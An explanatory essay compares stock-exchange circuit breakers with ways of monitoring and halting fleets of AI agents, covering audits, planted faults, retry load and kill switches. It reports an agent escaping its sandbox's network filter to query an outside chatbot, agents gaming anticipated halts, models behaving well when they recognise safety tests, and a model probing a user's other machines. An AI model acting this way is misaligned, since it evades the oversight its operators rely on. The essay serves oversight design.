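A model's failure rate in real use is the equivalent of price impact. A developer can measure it only after deployment, and only if monitoring still catches the failures.

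## Measuring the margin and halting automatically

Operators can measure how much margin they have left before harm occurs in real use. They can track how much finished work does not need to be redone, how much capacity is spare, how the system responds to a small extra load, how many planted faults the checkers catch, and how many errors turn up in random audits. All of these take more effort to produce than a count of finished tasks. Some can also trigger an automatic halt, and stock exchanges have experience of how halts succeed and fail.

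### Work that stays done

The comparison that exposed circular trading in 2010 works for any system that can pass work around:

net-to-gross ratio = work that stays done ÷ all activity

Suppose a company's support agents make 12,000 tool calls one Monday and close 620 tickets, and customers reopen 20 of them within a week. The agents settled 600 problems, so the ratio of settled problems to calls is 600 ÷ 12,000, or 5 percent. On a later Monday the agents make 30,000 calls and close 750 tickets, but customers reopen 150 within a week. Calls and closed tickets both rose, but the agents again settled 600 problems, so the ratio dropped to 2 percent.

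To calculate this ratio, the operator has to follow each ticket through every agent that handles it and then wait to see whether it stays closed, which is too slow for emergencies. A cruder version, accepted requests divided by all requests, is available immediately. It would have exposed the run in which Anthropic's agents sent 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs.

The normal ratio differs between systems, so a low figure is hard to interpret without earlier figures from the same system. The high-frequency traders in the E-mini had low ratios every day, and the warning sign was a fall below their usual level. The ratio also drops when tasks get harder, and a company can inflate it by making tickets difficult to reopen.

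Operators can also look for the circulation directly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of large groups of agents, suggests catching collusion by searching records of transactions between agents for circular patterns. The same search would find agents that pass work in circles without intending to deceive.

### Spare capacity and small disturbances

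Spare capacity is easy to define:

spare capacity = (maximum − load) ÷ maximum

The maximum is hard to measure. Reviewers who can properly check 100 items a day may get through 120 under pressure by skimming, which would make capacity appear to have grown. The maximum is better defined as the highest rate at which reviewers still catch a stated share of faults. The safe load can also be well below the maximum, because retries can double the load once a service slows down.

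An operator can avoid some of these problems by adding a small, known load and measuring the response. This is the closest counterpart of price impact:

response = change in waiting time ÷ items added

The table uses the simplest model of a queue, in which items arrive at random and one checker handles them one at a time. The average time in days from an item's arrival to its finished review is then 1 ÷ (maximum − load). The checker can handle 100 items in an eight-hour day, and the operator adds two.

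| Items arriving per day | Average time before | Average time with two more | Response per added item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 80 | 24 minutes | 26.7 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 95 | 96 minutes | 160 minutes | 32 minutes |

Two extra items raise throughput by 2 or 3 percent in every row, so a throughput chart would barely distinguish the rows. The response is about 100 times as large in the last row as in the first. But waiting times vary widely from day to day, so the operator would need to repeat the test many times to measure a small response reliably.

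A system can also pass a disturbance test while close to failure. Some systems absorb every small shock and then collapse after a slightly larger one, as the simulated server did in the study of retry storms. Larger test loads would reveal such a threshold, but they could cause the failure they are meant to predict. An operator could reduce that risk by testing a copy of the system, or by running the test when extra staff are available and stopping it as soon as the queue fails to clear. Recording how long the queue takes to return to normal would also help, because a slower recovery suggests that the margin is shrinking.

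### Planted faults

Spare capacity and waiting times do not measure how well people check the work. To find that out, a team can use seeded faults, known errors that it plants in the stream of work:

share caught = planted faults caught ÷ planted faults

Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80 percent. The volume of work then triples, and they find only 15.

| | Before | After volume triples |
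|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Planted faults caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Real faults found | 16 | 18 |
| Estimated real faults (found ÷ share caught) | 20 | 60 |
| Estimated real faults missed | 4 | 42 |

Reviewers complete three times as many reviews and find slightly more real faults, but more than ten times as many faults go undetected. Without the planted faults, a manager could easily conclude that checking had kept up.

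Fifty planted faults are enough to detect a drop from 40 caught to 15. Catching 40 is compatible with a true catch rate of roughly 67 to 89 percent, and catching 15 with a rate of roughly 19 to 44 percent. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. A fall from 80 to 70 percent would be much harder to confirm.

The method takes up reviewers' time, and someone has to remove every planted fault before the work goes into use. It also assumes that planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. If the planted faults are more obvious, the catch rate will be too high. Reviewers may also recognise them and pay attention only to those, much as a model can behave well because it recognises a safety test.

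AI researchers already use seeded faults, mostly in single experiments. Anthropic's study of approval fatigue used them, as did the test in which an accounting system detected none of 100 planted errors. When OpenAI redeployed a model that works on long tasks, it similarly replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In one of those, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring the same user's other live machines.

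Replaying a real incident is a more realistic test than inventing a fault. But if engineers built the safeguard after that incident, they already knew what it had to catch, so the replay is an easier test than a fault they have never seen.

### Random audits

Planted faults measure the share of errors that checkers catch. An operator can estimate how many errors remain by having independent auditors check a random sample of finished work. If the auditors find six errors in 300 tasks, the estimated error rate is 2 percent. If they find none, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent.

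The sample doesn't have to grow with the volume of work. Auditing 300 tasks takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each, and it gives almost the same bound on the error rate whether the agents completed 10,000 tasks or a million. This makes audits one of the few checks that can keep up with AI output. But an error rate of 1 percent across a million tasks still means 10,000 errors.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. If one task in 10,000 causes serious harm, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including one. An operator can examine a larger share of the high-stakes tasks and adjust the overall estimate for the oversampling, but must first know which tasks are high-stakes.

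Auditors also make mistakes. If they catch only half of the errors in their sample, the true error rate is twice what they report. They are more likely to miss the same errors as the original checkers if they use the same AI model or rely on the same documents. The operator should choose the sample after the work is finished, so that nobody can take extra care over the tasks that auditors will see.

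Auditors need to check how an agent completed a task as well as the result. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, points out that task-completion rates count successes achieved through unsafe behaviour along with safe ones. A software agent that fixed a bug by copying a colleague's password would likewise count as a success in an audit that checked only the fix.

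No AI developer appears to have published a regular series of random audits or disturbance tests for a live fleet of agents. Both are established ideas, but it is unclear how well they would work at that scale.

### Effort that rises while output stays level

Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations and technical systems cope with surprises. Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes decompensation, a pattern in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt as problems accumulate.

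At first, automatic responses make up for a growing disturbance, so the output stays steady until they reach their limit. For example, an autopilot can keep an aircraft level while ice builds up on one wing by turning the controls further and further in the other direction. Eventually the controls can go no further and the aircraft rolls suddenly. A pilot who watched only whether the wings were level would have no warning, but the position of the controls would have shown the problem much earlier.

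The same can happen to an agent service. In this invented example, the service receives 1,000 tasks and can make at most 2,000 attempts a day. The tasks gradually become harder, and the agents retry until they succeed.

| Week | Attempts needed per finished task | Capacity used | Tasks finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 55% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 95% | 1,000 |
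| 4 | 2.5 | 100% | 800 |

For three weeks the number of finished tasks doesn't change, although each one takes steadily more effort. An operator who charts only finished tasks would notice the trouble in the fourth week, when the backlog has already begun to grow by 200 tasks a day. By charting attempts per finished task, the operator would notice it in the second week.

People often supply the extra effort. Woods (2019) argues that systems keep running because people provide additional capacity to adapt, which usually goes unnoticed. His "Law of Fluency" holds that well-adapted work looks easy, which hides the difficulties people are handling. Reviewers who work evenings to clear a queue of AI-written code may keep delivery on schedule for months, so their overtime would be a better warning sign than missed deadlines.

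The E-mini market also went through something like the first phase. By 2:41 the high-frequency traders already held about four-fifths of the largest position that Kirilenko and colleagues observed them holding. Nobody in the market could see this, because the exchange keeps individual traders' positions confidential.

Token use is a measure of activity, so a manager may mistake a rise in it for growing demand. Dividing token use by the number of finished tasks removes some of the ambiguity. A rise in tokens per task can still be harmless, for example if customers have started to bring more complex problems, but it gives the operator a reason to investigate.

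### What should trigger a trading halt

Measures like these help only if someone acts on them in time. Exchanges therefore halt trading automatically when a measure crosses a limit, and their choice of measure matters a lot.

The pause that interrupted the E-mini's fall in 2010 was based on price, not volume. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it was meant to prevent cascades of stop orders (instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level) when the order book is too thin to absorb them. The six-point limit was only about 0.6 percent of the price at that day's low, but any amount of trading could occur within it without triggering a pause.

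This was a sensible choice because a price range indirectly tests price impact. The trigger fires when heavy selling coincides with missing depth, which is the dangerous case.

The exchange was also designed to reopen with the same auction that starts each trading day, which collects orders and then executes them at a single price. Slower buyers can take part in an auction because speed matters less while orders accumulate. Pauses lasted five to 20 seconds, depending on the contract.

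After the crash, US regulators introduced similar protection for individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), under a system called limit up-limit down. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a study by staff at the SEC, describe how it worked in 2015:

- Each security has a reference price, normally its average price over the past five minutes. The system updates it only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent.
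- Trades cannot take place outside a band around that price. For large companies' shares and the more heavily traded ETFs, the band was 5 percent either way for most of the day and 10 percent in the first 15 minutes. For most other securities it was twice as wide.
- If the lowest offer stays at the bottom of the band for more than 15 seconds, or the highest bid stays at the top, trading pauses for at least five minutes.

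The band immediately blocks trades at extreme prices, and trading pauses only if the price doesn't recover. The pause applies to every exchange and off-exchange venue, so fast traders can't move to one that is still open, as they could in 2010.

### When more than a thousand halts came at once

On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the open after a sell-off that began in China. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, trading was halted 1,278 times that day in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that consists mostly of ETFs. That is an average of almost four halts per product.

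Some of the safeguards weakened others. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that procedures meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by ETFs from trading at the New York Stock Exchange's open. An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because market makers buy the fund when it becomes too cheap. According to Hedge Fund Alpha, many stopped buying that morning because they lacked the data to value those shares. ETF prices then fell faster, which triggered more halts.

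The limits could also slow a recovery. Suppose a fund's average price over five minutes has dropped to $80, while its shares are worth $95. With a 10 percent band, nobody can trade above $88 until the reference price rises, and a strong rebound may trigger another pause.

A separate rule would have halted the whole market if the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 percent. According to SpotGamma, a market analysis firm, the fund that tracks the index, SPY, was down 7.8 percent at 9:35, but the index never showed a fall of much more than 5 percent. Its official value still depended on old prices for shares that hadn't opened. SPY had recovered to a loss of 4.2 percent by 9:40, so a full halt may not have been necessary, but the delayed openings would have kept the rule from working properly even if it had been.

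Gerig and Murphy examined which funds paused. Of the 926 in their sample, 231 did, and trading in the first hour averaged 7.5 times its level on the previous four Mondays. They divided the funds into quarters by several measures and compared the top quarter with the bottom one:

| Measure | How likely the top quarter was to pause, compared with the bottom |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the S&P 500 | 21 times as likely |
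| Rise in volume that morning | 7 times as likely |
| Loss of depth at the open | 5 times as likely |
| Usual turnover (shares traded ÷ shares in existence) | One-third as likely |

Neither a fund's usual daily dollar volume nor its usual depth predicted whether it would pause. This weakens the case for using dollar volume to determine which ETFs get the narrower bands, as the limits currently do. The turnover result somewhat supports trusting active markets, but how far a fund had departed from its normal state was a stronger predictor.

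The jump in volume is less useful as a warning than it appears in the table. Gerig and Murphy measured depth in the first minute, before most of the pauses, but they measured volume over the first hour. Of the funds that paused, 78 percent did so for the first time in the first 15 minutes, so some of the extra trading may have been a response to the price swings. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, at 0.13, so a fund's surge in volume gave little indication of how much depth it had lost.

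Hedge Fund Alpha notes that limit up-limit down was designed for problems in single securities, such as a mistyped order, and not for hundreds of pauses at once. The correlation with the S&P 500 helps explain why so many pauses came at once. Investors who want to get out of US shares quickly tend to sell the funds that track them, which puts all of those funds under pressure together. According to The Trade, the SEC's study found that opening procedures and trading regulations had made the volatility worse. That is a strong argument for testing how halts interact, but not for abolishing them, since the study can't show what prices would have done without them.

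### Selling before the door closes

A more general objection is that an approaching halt can speed up selling, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor sees a price nearing its limit and expects a 50 percent chance of a pause, after which trading would resume 6 percent lower. The expected loss from waiting is 3 percent, so it makes sense to sell now at a 1 percent discount. The sale pushes the price closer to the limit and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

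The effect should be weaker if a pause is short or hard to anticipate. In 2010 the price reached the E-mini's limit within about a second and the pause lasted five seconds, so investors had little time or reason to sell in advance. They have more reason to avoid a pause of five minutes or more. We can't tell from the August 2015 data how strong the effect is, because the same bad news could have caused both the selling and the pauses.

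An AI agent that expects a halt might likewise hurry through a risky step to finish its task first. Tomašev and colleagues propose withholding details of the monitoring and oversight systems from all agents to prevent them from gaming the rules. This would make a limit harder to anticipate, but agents might still learn where it is by running into it. Secrecy would also make planning harder for the companies that own the agents.

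### Circuit breakers for AI agents

The same paper proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents buy and sell services from one another. Automatic monitors would look for signs such as a rapid increase in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a surge in the creation of new tools. The response would depend on the severity:

- The system could first raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market.
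- In a serious case, it could pause all non-essential activity.
- After a halt, normal activity would resume only once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

A surge in activity would therefore slow the agents down, whereas a surge in 2010 sped up the fund company's program. The proposal dates from December 2025 and does not include a test.

Treating a surge as an alarm is safer than treating it as a sign of health, but it can still lead to errors. Many surges are harmless, like the quarter-end trading in Treasury futures on 31 March 2025, and agents could do serious damage slowly, without any surge. A trigger that required both a surge and a fall in the share of accepted requests would cause fewer false alarms, but it would still miss an attack in which every request succeeded.

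False alarms limit how drastic an automatic response can be. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Halting every flagged task would stop ten harmless tasks a day, or about 300 for each real emergency if there were one a month. Staff would probably begin restarting tasks without looking, just as users approve commands without reading them. Slowing an agent down is less disruptive than stopping it, which is a good argument for a graduated response.

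Monitoring also requires extra computing power, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at 20 percent during development.

Stopping can itself cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that the safest response for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may be a controlled move to a low-risk position. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in neither the old system nor the new one. Tomašev and colleagues add that a halt must also apply to any work the agent has delegated, and that the system needs a safe way to resume after a false alarm.

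Which agents a halt can stop depends on who controls them. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems governed by one organisation, shared systems in which several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can stop its own agents, but in a shared system it needs the other organisations to cooperate, and on the open internet there may be nobody who can stop every agent. Exchanges had a simpler problem in 2010, because a regulator could require every trading venue to pause together.

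According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, one US bill introduced in July 2026 would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while another would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies. Some experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres designed to keep working if any one of them fails, and the developer may not control them all.

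### Thirty-five seconds to stop a model

OpenAI has put safeguards in place, which it described on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the statement, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

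The halt system connects all the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run models, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It is designed to keep working when other systems fail and to stop the models' output if it breaks down itself. Without this default, a fault in the halt system would leave the models running with no quick way to stop them.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a large computing system, but it is two and a half times as long as the 14 seconds in which high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 2010. At that pace, they would have traded 67,500 contracts before an order to halt took full effect. However, the E-mini fell for 13 minutes, so a halt ordered at 2:41 would have stopped trading well before the worst of the fall.

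The 35 seconds also begin only once someone, or an automatic rule, has decided to intervene. The total delay is:

time exposed = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot, and stopping it took much longer than detecting it. Stan reports that staff acknowledged an alert within about 15 minutes of the first successful question. But the run failed to stop automatically as expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. The agent therefore had access for roughly 160 minutes. If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and the halt had taken effect within 35 seconds, the total would have been about 16 minutes.

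For actions that do damage in less than 35 seconds, an operator needs a limit that, like a price band, blocks the action before it happens. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above a set amount, however quickly an agent asks. To set such limits, the operator has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, while a general halt can also respond to dangers the operator didn't foresee.

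The failed stop in September is a good reason to test halts regularly. An operator could plant a harmless alarm at a random time, check that the right job stops, and record how long each stage takes, including the human decision. Stan reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.
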